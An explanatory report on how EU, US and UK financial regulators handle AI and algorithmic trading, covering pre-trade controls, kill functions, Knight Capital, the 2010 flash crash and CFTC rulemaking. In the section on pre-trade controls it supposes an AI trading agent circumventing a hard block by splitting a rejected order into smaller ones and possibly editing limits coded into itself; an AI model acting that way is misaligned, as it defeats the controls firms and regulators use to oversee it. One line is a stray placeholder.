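# How Financial Regulators Treat AI in Trading, Credit and Investment Decisions, and Whether Their Rules Cover Interacting Systems

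## Where AI acts in finance and who regulates it

Banks, brokers, fund managers and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose and carry out trades, assess loan applications, detect fraud and answer customers. Few of the laws that govern these firms mention AI. Regulators rely mostly on technology-neutral rules, which set the same duty whatever tool a firm uses. For example, a US lender must give a rejected applicant its reasons, whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision. The European Union's AI Act goes further by classifying a few financial uses as high-risk and attaching extra duties to them.

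Nearly all of these rules address a single firm and its own systems. In a market, however, many firms' systems react to one another, sometimes within a fraction of a second. Much of the dispute over AI in finance is about whether duties on individual firms can prevent harm that no single firm's system would cause alone.

### One order, three kinds of software

Suppose a fund wants to sell 39,000 shares in a company during one trading day. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the fund splits the order into slices.

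A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that a programmer wrote out in full, such as "sell 500 shares every five minutes, and stop if the price falls below $20." Anyone who reads the code can work out what it will do in any situation, including its mistakes, such as selling steadily when almost no buyers are left.

Engineers train a machine-learning model instead of writing its rules by hand. They give a training program records of past orders (their size, the time of day, how busy the market was, how far the price moved), and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those records. The model might then estimate that selling 500 shares will cost the fund two cents a share now and one cent after lunch, so the trading software waits. Engineers can learn little from reading the model's numbers, so the firm tests the model on orders that it kept out of the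 training data. This test works well only for markets that resemble the past. Trading desks have long used such models. "Algorithmic traders have been using machine learning forever," Liz Martin of the crypto exchange Coinbase told Ang (2026) in *Who's trading your crypto?*.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, here a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and can act, for example by placing orders or moving money. A fund manager might tell it to sell the fund's entire stake in a company by tonight without moving the price much, and to check in if there is serious news. The agent looks up the holding, reads the news, picks one of the broker's selling programs, sends orders, checks the prices it got and changes its plan. It may take different steps if given the same instruction again, and reading a misleading article could change what it does.

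Firms combine agents, fixed-rule algorithms and machine-learning models. For example, an agent may pass an order to a fixed-rule algorithm, which may use a machine-learning model to set the size of each slice. Using any of them can count as algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides features of an order, such as timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention.

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, argues that agents shift the important human decision from the individual trade to the design of the software. In its account, a human used to decide on each trade and answer for it at that point. With agents, people instead set the limits, the thresholds and the rules for when the software must ask a person, while portfolio managers stay accountable for the results. That description is fair, but it also fits fixed-rule algorithms, since nobody approves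 each slice of 500 shares. Agents differ from those algorithms because their designers cannot list beforehand the steps they might take.

### The life of a trade and the life of a loan

The sale of the 39,000 shares starts when a manager decides, or a model's output indicates, that the fund should own less of the company. Machine-learning models forecast returns at this stage, and language models summarise company reports and news. The fund's trading desk then decides how to sell. Automatic checks called pre-trade controls can block an order before it reaches the market, for example if someone typed 3.9 million instead of 39,000. These checks tend to be fixed rules, because a firm wants a limit to work the same way every time.

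Execution software, which often includes a machine-learning model, splits a sell order into slices and sends them to exchanges, where matching systems pair them with buyers. A clearing house then stands between buyer and seller to protect each if the other fails to deliver. In the United States, the trade settles one business day after it is made, when the shares and cash change hands. Back offices use AI to reconcile records and flag trades that look likely to fail. Brokers, exchanges and regulators search the flow of orders for signs of manipulation. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies now also use AI to monitor exposures and communications. *Agents are invading. Will it stick?* (Graham, 2026) finds that agentic features are becoming common in capital-markets workflow software.

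A loan moves more slowly. The applicant fills in a form, and the lender checks identity and looks for fraud. Machine-learning models detect fraud well because they can compare the application with many earlier ones. The lender buys a credit file from a credit bureau, and a scoring model then estimates the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. This model may be a traditional scorecard, which adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, or a machine-learning model that weighs hundreds of variables.

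The lender applies cut-offs to the model's estimate to reach a decision. Suppose the model puts the chance of default at 4 per cent. The lender's policy might approve anyone below 5 per cent, refuse anyone above 10 and send the rest to a human underwriter. People at the lender choose the cut-offs, so a bad refusal can come from either the estimate or the policy. After the decision, the lender sets the interest rate, tells the applicant the outcome and watches the account for signs of trouble, often with more models. Language models can read payslips and draft letters at several of these points. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) lists fraud detection, core operations and risk management as the areas that AI is already improving, and customers don't see most of that work.

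One firm's software affects another's more quickly in trading than in lending, because a large sell order changes the price that every other trader sees. A refused loan has little effect on other lenders, whose decisions become similar mainly when they buy the same credit scores or train their models on the same data.

### Who the regulators are

| Body | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Writes and enforces US rules for futures, swaps and other derivatives, and oversees the exchanges that list them |
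| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Writes and enforces US rules for shares, bonds, investment funds, brokers and advisers |
| US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) | Examine banks from the inside, write safety rules and order a bank to stop an unsafe practice |
| EU supervisory authorities for banking (EBA), securities markets (ESMA) and insurance and pensions (EIOPA) | Draft technical standards that the European Commission adopts as law, and issue guidelines; national authorities supervise most firms |
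| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Licenses UK financial firms, and writes and enforces rules on how they treat customers and behave in markets |
| Bank of England | Supervises UK banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), and watches over the financial system as a whole |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Assesses countries' financial systems and advises their governments; makes no rules for firms |

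The documents these bodies publish vary widely in legal force. Legislatures pass statutes, and courts enforce them. Statutes tend to be general, so legislatures often leave the detail to an agency, which writes rules. A US agency must normally publish a draft rule, take public comments and explain its final text. The rule then binds firms as law, unless a court finds that the agency went beyond what the statute allows.

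Staff guidance is weaker, since it tells firms how officials interpret existing law or what they expect to find in examinations, and a firm does not break the law merely by departing from it. A bank will still think carefully before departing from guidance that its examiners use. EU guidelines are somewhat stronger than American guidance because firms must make every effort to comply, and a national authority that declines to follow a guideline must say so and explain why.

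A report records what officials found or think, and it is not binding. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and AI testing schemes, has similarly little binding force. Firms cannot breach these examples, though a sensible firm will read them to learn what its supervisor approved of. Officials can therefore discuss AI agents at length in a document without requiring anyone to do anything about them.

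### Supervising a firm and supervising the system

An official who supervises the fund would ask whether it tested its selling software, whether someone capped the size of its orders, and who can switch the software off. Suppose the answers are satisfactory, but 200 funds of the same size run similar software, and one piece of news sets them all selling on the same morning. Together they send 7.8 million shares to the market, and the price collapses even though every order is within its limit.

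System-level supervisors look for that outcome. They focus on systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads across the financial system. Their tools include stress tests, simulations, data from many firms at once and market-wide measures such as trading halts. Fewer bodies do this work. In Britain it is done by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, in the United States by a council of the heads of the main regulators, and in the EU by the European Systemic Risk Board. These bodies rely heavily on warnings and recommendations to other authorities, although the British committee can also issue binding directions in some areas.

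The Bank of England is working on AI risks both at individual firms and across the financial system. In supervising individual firms, it and the PRA have made AI a priority for 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a law firm summary. On system-wide risks, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is running scenarios and simulations focused on herding, in which many traders move the same way at once. The Bank is also working with foreign authorities on how AI agents might affect trading. The simulations can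 show how severe herding might become, but they do not by themselves require any firm to act differently.

### How far AI had got by late 2026

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (CCAF, 2026), a worldwide survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes AI as "no longer a peripheral experiment in financial services". *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises caution about banks' claims for AI agents, because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no agreed way to measure the return on it.

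The most useful figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published on 26 October 2026 in which the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms how much freedom their AI agents have. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises the main results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 per cent used AI, compared with 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022, though the regulators warn that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56 per cent of the systems that firms reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had put foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, at 17 per cent of uses. The categories differ a little, but not enough to explain the increase.

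The 105 firms that completed the full survey answered the questions about agents:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The headline figure, that 80 per cent of firms have deployed agents, therefore depends on counting software that helps a person decide. If an agent has to be able to act, 46 per cent is probably the better figure. The 2 per cent at the bottom is about two firms. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9 per cent expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. Approving customer outcomes is the category closest to lending, and its low figure suggests that lenders had barely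 begun to use agents in credit decisions, although they have used scoring models for decades. The sample is small, and the firms all operate in Britain and reported on themselves.

Other findings from the survey bear on how alike firms' systems may become. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35 per cent in 2024, and three companies accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24 per cent of firms claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

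Professional traders and their firms are reluctant to let AI make trading decisions on its own. 凤凰网 relays a *Financial Times* report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades alone. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports the same pattern from another survey, in which nearly half of firms had generative AI in production. Traders quoted in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders have an interest in keeping their jobs, but their employers, who would save on salaries, are cautious too. The reluctance concerns software that decides what to trade, since older algorithms have handled much of the work of placing orders for years.

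Retail customers can already use AI trading agents, though professionals are holding back from them. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 the US broker began offering agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. Agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform, or about 200 per account, so the figure probably includes much besides completed trades. According to Ang, the crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit also have agentic trading features.

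Other large institutions have shut the door on agents that customers bring from outside. 中财网 placeholder

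## Algorithmic trading: what the rules require of firms and exchanges

European and American rules on computerised trading predate AI agents, but they cover most of what an agent can do in a market. The EU's rules are more detailed. Its Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) has applied since January 2018. Article 17 sets duties for investment firms that trade by algorithm, and Article 48 does so for exchanges. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which the European Commission adopted in 2016, spells out the firms' duties, starting with a chapter titled *General organisational requirements*.

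Neither the directive nor that regulation deals specifically with AI. ESMA filled part of the gap on 26 February 2026 with its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing has less force than EU guidelines because nobody has to comply with it or explain why they don't, but it will probably still shape supervision. The Dutch markets regulator AFM announced in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) that it would build ESMA's recommendations into its own work. The EU AI Act adds little for now because trading is not among its high-risk uses, though the law firm Linklaters points out that transparency duties may apply to trading systems intended to deal directly with people.

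### What counts as algorithmic trading

Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a trading venue, confirm them, process them without setting any parameter, or handle completed trades.

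The questions and answers that ESMA (2022) keeps on market structure include a December 2016 entry on order routers. A router falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading if it only picks the exchange, but inside it if it also splits the order or moves the unfilled part elsewhere as prices change. The software that slices up the fund's 39,000 shares therefore counts as algorithmic trading, however simple its rules are. The law firm Macfarlanes warns in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that the definition could cover seemingly basic order processing.

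A language model that suggests trades is harder to classify. It might read the morning's news and tell a trader that a company looks overpriced. If the trader then decides how much to sell, when and at what price, and places the order by hand, ESMA does not count this as algorithmic trading. If the model fills in the whole order ticket and the trader only clicks "approve", ESMA does count it, because software still set the order's parameters. A firm could contest this, since a trader who studies every ticket and rejects half of them is intervening quite a lot. But ESMA's reading is safer because it stops firms from avoiding the rules by having someone click "approve" on every order.

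ESMA's exemption for algorithms that only make suggestions is unclear, because ESMA also lists machine-learning strategies that merely influence an order's parameters as covered. The testing rules are clearer. The recitals of the European Commission's 2016 text of the regulation exempt only pure investment-decision algorithms whose orders people execute by non-automated means. If the model's decisions go to an execution algorithm, the firm must test the model too.

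An agent that writes and runs its own strategy clearly meets the definition. However, ESMA's definitions leave unclear what the firm has to test. ESMA describes a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective, and expects each strategy to be testable and distinguishable from others. If every program the agent writes is a new strategy, the firm must test each one and have a designated person approve it before the agent can run it. If the agent itself is the strategy, the firm tests it once, but the test covers only a small part of what the agent might later do. A cautious firm would let the agent choose only among strategies that the firm has already tested.

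### Before the software trades

Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm to have a clear method for developing and testing its algorithms before it deploys or substantially updates them. The method must ensure that the software does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that staff can switch it off. The firm must run these tests away from the live trading system. It must also run conformance tests, which check that its software communicates properly with the exchange's matching system. A person chosen by senior management then authorises deployment.

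A model that retrains every night on the day's trades changes without anyone editing it, so it is less clear when to retest it than with a fixed-rule algorithm. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material, untested change, but it sets no threshold. On a strict reading, a model that retrains nightly could need a test and an approval every morning. Firms can avoid most of this difficulty by freezing the model while it trades and releasing a retrained version after testing, perhaps once a month.

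Freezing a model does not help if it gives different answers to the same input. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one run out of a thousand, a firm that tests it a hundred times has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the mistake. The firm would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The regulation sets no number of runs or acceptable failure rate, so firms and their supervisors have to work those out.

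Test environments also lack the live software of other firms. A replay of past market data does not show how other traders would have reacted to the orders under test. A simulator can include traders who react, but its designers have to guess how those traders would behave. So a firm can conclude in good faith that its algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading while knowing little about how the algorithm will behave among many similar ones.

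Controlled deployment works better for unpredictable models. Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must cap the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses. In its recitals, the Commission calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage. These limits apply whatever the model has learned. But the duty to set them applies before deployment, so a model that drifts gradually may never trigger it again.

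Once a year, a firm must stress test its systems to check that they can handle heavy load. It must run them at twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months. These tests reveal little about how a model will trade. A model could pass and still sell everything in a crash, so the firm has to look for that in its ordinary testing.

### While the software trades

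The regulation requires five automatic pre-trade controls:

- price collars, which block orders too far from a set price range;
- a maximum value for each order;
- a maximum number of shares or contracts for each order;
- a limit on messages sent to the exchange;
- a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person switches it back on.

ESMA's advice on these controls follows a European flash crash on 2 May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss the pop-up warnings without reading them all. ESMA now distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks, which a trader may override,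 and treats hard blocks as mandatory. It also expects firms to apply limits to the whole order and to each slice of it, and to check the running total of the slices.

These controls apply to an order regardless of the reasoning behind it, so they suit learning models well. ESMA asks firms to set them with the full range of possible trading signals in mind, including signals from neural networks and generative AI. An agent, however, may respond to a rejected order for 39,000 shares by trying four orders of 9,750, because its goal is to complete the sale. ESMA does not let traders get round a hard block by splitting the order. To hold an agent to the same standard, a firm should keep the limits in separate software that the agent cannot edit. ESMA's suggestion to code limits into the algorithm itself, where possible, is poor advice for an agent that writes code.

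Some clients send orders straight to an exchange under their broker's trading code, an arrangement called direct electronic access. The broker must pass these orders through its own pre-trade controls, whatever controls the client has. If the client is not a regulated investment firm, the broker alone is responsible for the client's compliance. That gives brokers a strong reason to ask which agents their clients are running.

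Every firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every venue. Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades already made, and an agent that still has access can send new orders a moment later. The firm must therefore also have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without causing disorderly trading. With an agent, this would mean revoking its permission to trade as well as cancelling its orders. A firm that shuts down an agent halfway through a hedge may be left with a position that someone has to manage by hand.

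Firms must also run two kinds of surveillance. The trader in charge and an independent risk team both monitor trading in real time for signs of disorder, with alerts within five seconds. A separate automated system searches all the firm's orders for signs of market manipulation. Its alerts are due by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of the next trading day if people do part of the work. Both requirements apply fully to models that change. But an alert for unexpected trading is useful only if someone has worked out what trading to expect, which is harder with an agent that may reasonably take many different steps. The firm also sees only its own orders and those of its clients.

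Finally, the firm must review its algorithms, controls and governance once a year. Its risk managers write a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. ESMA wants national regulators to look at how firms treat AI in these reports. If a model changes monthly, a yearly report may describe a version the firm has already replaced, so the report should also cover how the firm controls changes.

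ESMA adds that algorithms should be explainable, and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It derives this from a much weaker rule, that compliance staff should have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, another law firm's analysis, notes that many AI tools may not be explainable. A firm can probably explain what data a neural network uses and how it behaved in tests, but it often cannot explain why the model made a particular trade.

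All of these duties still apply when a firm buys the model from a supplier. ESMA holds the investment firm fully and solely responsible, and expects it to understand the software well enough to control it. This is a demanding standard, since most firms in the UK survey did not claim to understand their suppliers' systems that well. Responsibility is less clear when one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it. ESMA puts the duty on the company that executes the order, but CMS questions how this would work in practice.

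### Knight Capital: one firm's software out of control

The closest US counterpart to these controls is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which dates from November 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must automatically block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes. The broker must control these limits itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The rule is much shorter than the EU regulation and does not separately require brokers to test algorithms.

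The rule had applied to Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, for about a year when the firm nearly collapsed. In late July 2012, Knight installed new order-routing code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held a function that the firm had stopped using years earlier, and on 1 August a flag in the new orders activated it. The old function sent out slices of an order but did not detect that the order was already complete, so it kept sending them.

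According to the SEC's later enforcement order, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million. After trading began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those run the old function too.

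Knight needed a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and a firm-wide capital limit that could stop trading automatically. The SEC found that it had neither. A limit on order size would not have helped, because each slice was small. The EU's throttle on repeated executions and ESMA's check on the running total of slices are both meant for this kind of fault. ESMA explains its check as a guard against "possible loops". Single-system rules, which make one firm responsible for its own system, are well suited to failures like Knight's, because Knight could have found and stopped the problem without knowing anything about other traders' software.

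The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, in its first case under the market access rule. Knight's collapse also helped bring about Regulation SCI, which the SEC proposed in March 2013 and adopted in November 2014. The regulation requires exchanges, clearing houses and the largest alternative trading venues to test their systems, plan for heavy traffic and outages, and report disruptions to the SEC. It does not cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to the Knight router that failed. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the plan in June 2025.

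### Tracing an order to an algorithm

After a failure, regulators need to know whose software did what. Under the EU regulation, a firm must be able to name the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order it has sent. The exchange's record of each order also identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that handled the execution. People are identified by a personal code, and algorithms by a code that the firm assigns. Each algorithm's code must be unique and stay the same over time and across markets.

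The record of the 39,000-share sale might show a portfolio manager as the decision-maker and the firm's algorithm number 17 as the executor. Where a person and an algorithm both take part in execution, the firm decides which was mainly responsible, using criteria it set beforehand. A regulator can then collect the records of everything algorithm 17 did that morning.

The codes are less useful for spotting correlated behaviour, in which many systems make the same trade at once because they are alike. Each firm invents its own codes, so if 20 firms rent the same model from one supplier, their orders carry 20 unrelated codes, and nothing in the records links them. Regulators could fix this fairly cheaply by requiring firms to report the supplier and version of any outside model.

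### What the exchange must do

An exchange sees the orders of all its members together, which no single firm can. MiFID II's title on *Regulated markets* requires exchanges to keep trading orderly even under severe stress, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) sets out how. An exchange must:

- have capacity for at least twice the highest number of messages per second of the past five years;
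- limit how many orders each member can send per second;
- apply its own price collars and order-size limits;
- monitor orders individually and in aggregate;
- be able to cancel a member's outstanding orders;
- keep mechanisms running that halt or slow trading when prices move sharply.

An exchange's members must certify that they have tested their algorithms against disorderly conditions, and must explain how. The exchange must offer them a realistic simulator or dummy securities for testing, but members may run these tests elsewhere, and the exchange need not judge whether the tests were adequate. EU law therefore makes the exchange, which has the best view of the whole market, responsible for stopping disorder, but leaves most of the work of predicting it to individual firms.

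Circuit breakers respond only to prices, so they work the same way whether people, fixed rules or a neural network caused the price move. EU exchanges set their own triggers and may keep the exact settings secret, which makes the breakers harder to exploit but harder for outsiders to assess. ESMA has issued guidelines to make the settings more consistent. In April 2025 it also sent the Commission draft standards on circuit breakers, in its *Final Report on Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025). According to Markets Media, ESMA aims to streamline how venues set their breakers and what they tell the public about them.

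### The flash crash: many firms' software reacting together

US exchanges had no common circuit breaker for individual shares on 6 May 2010. At 2:32 that afternoon, with markets already falling on worries about Greek debt, a US mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

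Staff of the SEC and the CFTC reconstructed what happened next in a joint report that September. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's circuit breaker paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the contracts then began to recover.

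By then the fall had spread to shares. Many firms' trading systems were designed to pause automatically when prices moved so fast, and as they did, buyers disappeared just when they were needed. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the securities' values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

Better testing at one firm might have prevented some of this. The fund's program had no price limit, and a tester could have asked what it would do if volume rose because the market was crashing. But the rest of the failure came from systems that were working normally. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017), a study of the exchange's records, found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. US authorities later prosecuted a London trader,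 Navinder Sarao, for manipulating the same futures market that day, though how much this contributed to the crash is disputed.

Most of the controls that followed apply to the whole market:

| Control | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Single-share pauses | June 2010 | Paused a share for five minutes after a 10 per cent move within five minutes |
| Ban on stub quotes | December 2010 | Stops market makers from posting placeholder prices such as one cent |
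| Consolidated audit trail | Rule adopted July 2012 | Collects US share and option orders in one database |
| Limit up-limit down | From April 2013 | Keeps each share's price within a moving band, and replaced the single-share pauses |
| Revised market-wide breaker | April 2013 | Halts all US share trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day |

Limit up-limit down sets a price band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, large companies' shares can trade up to 5 per cent above or below that average. If the average is $20, nobody can trade below $19 or above $21. If the market stays at either limit for 15 seconds, every US exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes, which gives people time to check what their software is doing.

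These pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply at the opening and limit up-limit down triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange). Trading firms normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other. With so many of those shares paused, the firms' software could not calculate what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

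## The CFTC: from a withdrawn trading rule to questions about AI agents

Three months after the trading pauses of August 2015, the CFTC proposed rules for computerised futures trading similar to the EU's. In 2020 it withdrew the proposal and gave exchanges a few broad duties instead. It has since treated AI as another tool that its existing rules cover. In 2026 its chairman began to ask publicly whether those rules are adequate for AI agents.

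### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

The CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) on 24 November 2015. Its definition of algorithmic trading was close to the one in MiFID II, but it exempted an order only if a person had typed in every parameter. A trader who clicked "approve" on an order ticket that software had filled in would have fallen under the rule. EU law leaves that case to ESMA's interpretation.

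Firms that traded by algorithm would have had to:

- register with the CFTC, if they traded their own money through direct electronic access and had not already registered;
- limit the size, price and frequency of their orders, and be able to cancel all of them at once;
- test each algorithm away from the live market, and have trained staff watch it while it traded;
- send their exchanges a yearly report on their controls;
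- keep all the source code they used in live trading, with a history of changes.

Clearing firms and exchanges would also have checked the same orders, making three layers of checks. The registration requirement mattered because many of the fastest futures traders were firms that traded only their own money and had never registered with the CFTC.

The duty to keep source code was the most disputed part of the proposal, which treated code as an ordinary business record that officials of the CFTC and the Justice Department can inspect without a subpoena. Trading firms considered their code their most valuable secret, and feared that hackers would steal it from a government computer or that a departing official would take the ideas to a rival. Timothy Massad, then the CFTC's chairman, argued that regulators sometimes need the code to work out what went wrong in a market, and that the agency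 would keep it confidential.

In November 2016 the Commission offered a compromise. Officials would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners had approved. The new version also covered only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day, and it cut the three layers of checks to two. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner, dissented because a firm could contest a subpoena before a judge but not a special call. Giancarlo became acting chairman two months later, and the proposal stalled.

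Source code would be less useful for investigating an AI agent, because the agent's own code may be short and most of its behaviour may come from a language model that another company runs. To reconstruct a bad trade, investigators would need to know which version of the model the agent used, what instructions it had, and what it read and did that day. The 2016 version of the rule would have preserved some of this information, since it would also have required firms to keep their trading systems' activity logs.

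### Three principles for exchanges

Under a new chairman, Heath Tarbert, the CFTC withdrew both versions in June 2020. On the same day it proposed three electronic trading risk principles for futures exchanges, and it adopted them that December. An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions and system anomalies linked to electronic trading. It must also put every electronic order through its own pre-trade controls and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

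Each exchange chooses its own controls. Tarbert favoured broad principles because exchanges know their markets well and can change a control much faster than an agency can amend a rule. Rostin Behnam, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the principles added little to what exchanges already did.

As a result, many firms that trade futures have no CFTC duty to test an algorithm before using it, although swap dealers must have policies for testing their trading programs, and clearing firms must automatically screen electronic orders against risk limits. Suppose a small firm lets an AI agent trade crude oil futures with the firm's own money. Under the EU's Article 17, the firm would have to test the agent, get a named person's approval and set cautious limits at launch. In the United States, the exchange would block an order that was too large, and the clearing firm would block one that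 broke the trading firm's risk limit, but no CFTC rule would require anyone to test beforehand how the agent behaves when the oil price halves.

The principles are better suited to problems that many systems cause together, because an exchange must guard against disruption in its market even when no single firm's software is at fault. However, an exchange controls only its own market, and the 2010 flash crash spread from futures to shares within minutes.

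### What staff told firms in 2024

On 25 January 2024, CFTC staff requested public comment on AI. They asked how firms used it in trading, risk management, compliance, cybersecurity, and dealings with customers. They also asked about the risks, including manipulation, decisions that nobody can explain, and dependence on a few suppliers.

On 2 May a subcommittee of the Technology Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advises the agency, published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Financial Markets*. It recommended that the CFTC:

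- hold a public roundtable and ask registered firms directly which kinds of AI they use, and for what;
- consider adopting a framework for managing AI risk, based on the one from the US standards agency NIST;
- list the existing rules that bear on AI, look for gaps, and then consider guidance or new rules;
- align its AI policies with those of the SEC, the Treasury and other agencies;
- join domestic and international discussions of AI, and pay for more expertise of its own.

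Only the second and third of these could lead fairly directly to new duties for firms. The others would help an agency that still knew little about how the firms it regulates were using AI.

Four CFTC divisions then issued a joint document, CFTC staff advisory 24-17 (2024), on 5 December. They described how they expected registered firms to use AI and matched each use to a duty that already existed:

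| Type of firm | AI use that staff expected | Existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Predicting orders so as to allocate computing capacity | Keep trading open, competitive and efficient |
| Exchanges | Detecting abusive trading | Keep enough compliance staff and resources to monitor the market |
| Exchanges | Building or buying AI systems | Follow accepted standards for reliability and security, and warn CFTC staff before material changes |
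| Clearing houses | Finding cyber weaknesses, and checking or updating code | Keep systems safe, and stay responsible for work done by suppliers |
| Clearing houses | Reviewing members' compliance and answering their questions | Apply the admission rules and monitor credit exposure to members |
| Clearing houses | Checking data and finding failed trades before settlement | Complete settlement on time |
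| Intermediaries | Calculating and collecting margin (collateral) on swaps | Confirm that the system performs adequately |
| Intermediaries | Drafting disclosures and account statements | Stay responsible for whether they comply with the rules |
| Intermediaries | Accounting for customers' money | Keep it separate from the firm's own |

"Intermediaries" here covers brokers, swap dealers, fund operators and trading advisers. If a fund operator uses a language model to write its investors' monthly statements and the model outputs a made-up return, the operator has broken the same rule as if an employee had fabricated the figure.

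The advisory creates no new obligations, as its disclaimer states, and it represents the views of the four divisions rather than the Commission. Staff still expected firms to assess the risks of AI, update their controls and check that any new use complies with the law. They also warned that AI might come up in routine examinations.

None of the advisory's examples for intermediaries involves AI that chooses or places trades, although the January request covered trading. The advisory is also addressed only to registered firms, so it does not cover firms that trade only their own money, which Regulation AT would have required to register.

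Behnam, by then chairman, called the document "a measured first step" and an example of the agency's "technology-neutral approach" in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory* (2024), issued the same day. According to Gilman, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in CFTC-Regulated Markets*, Commissioner Kristin Johnson supported the advisory but wanted more, including a task force on AI fraud, heavier penalties for fraudsters who use AI, and better information on how firms use the technology.

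### What the CFTC can see

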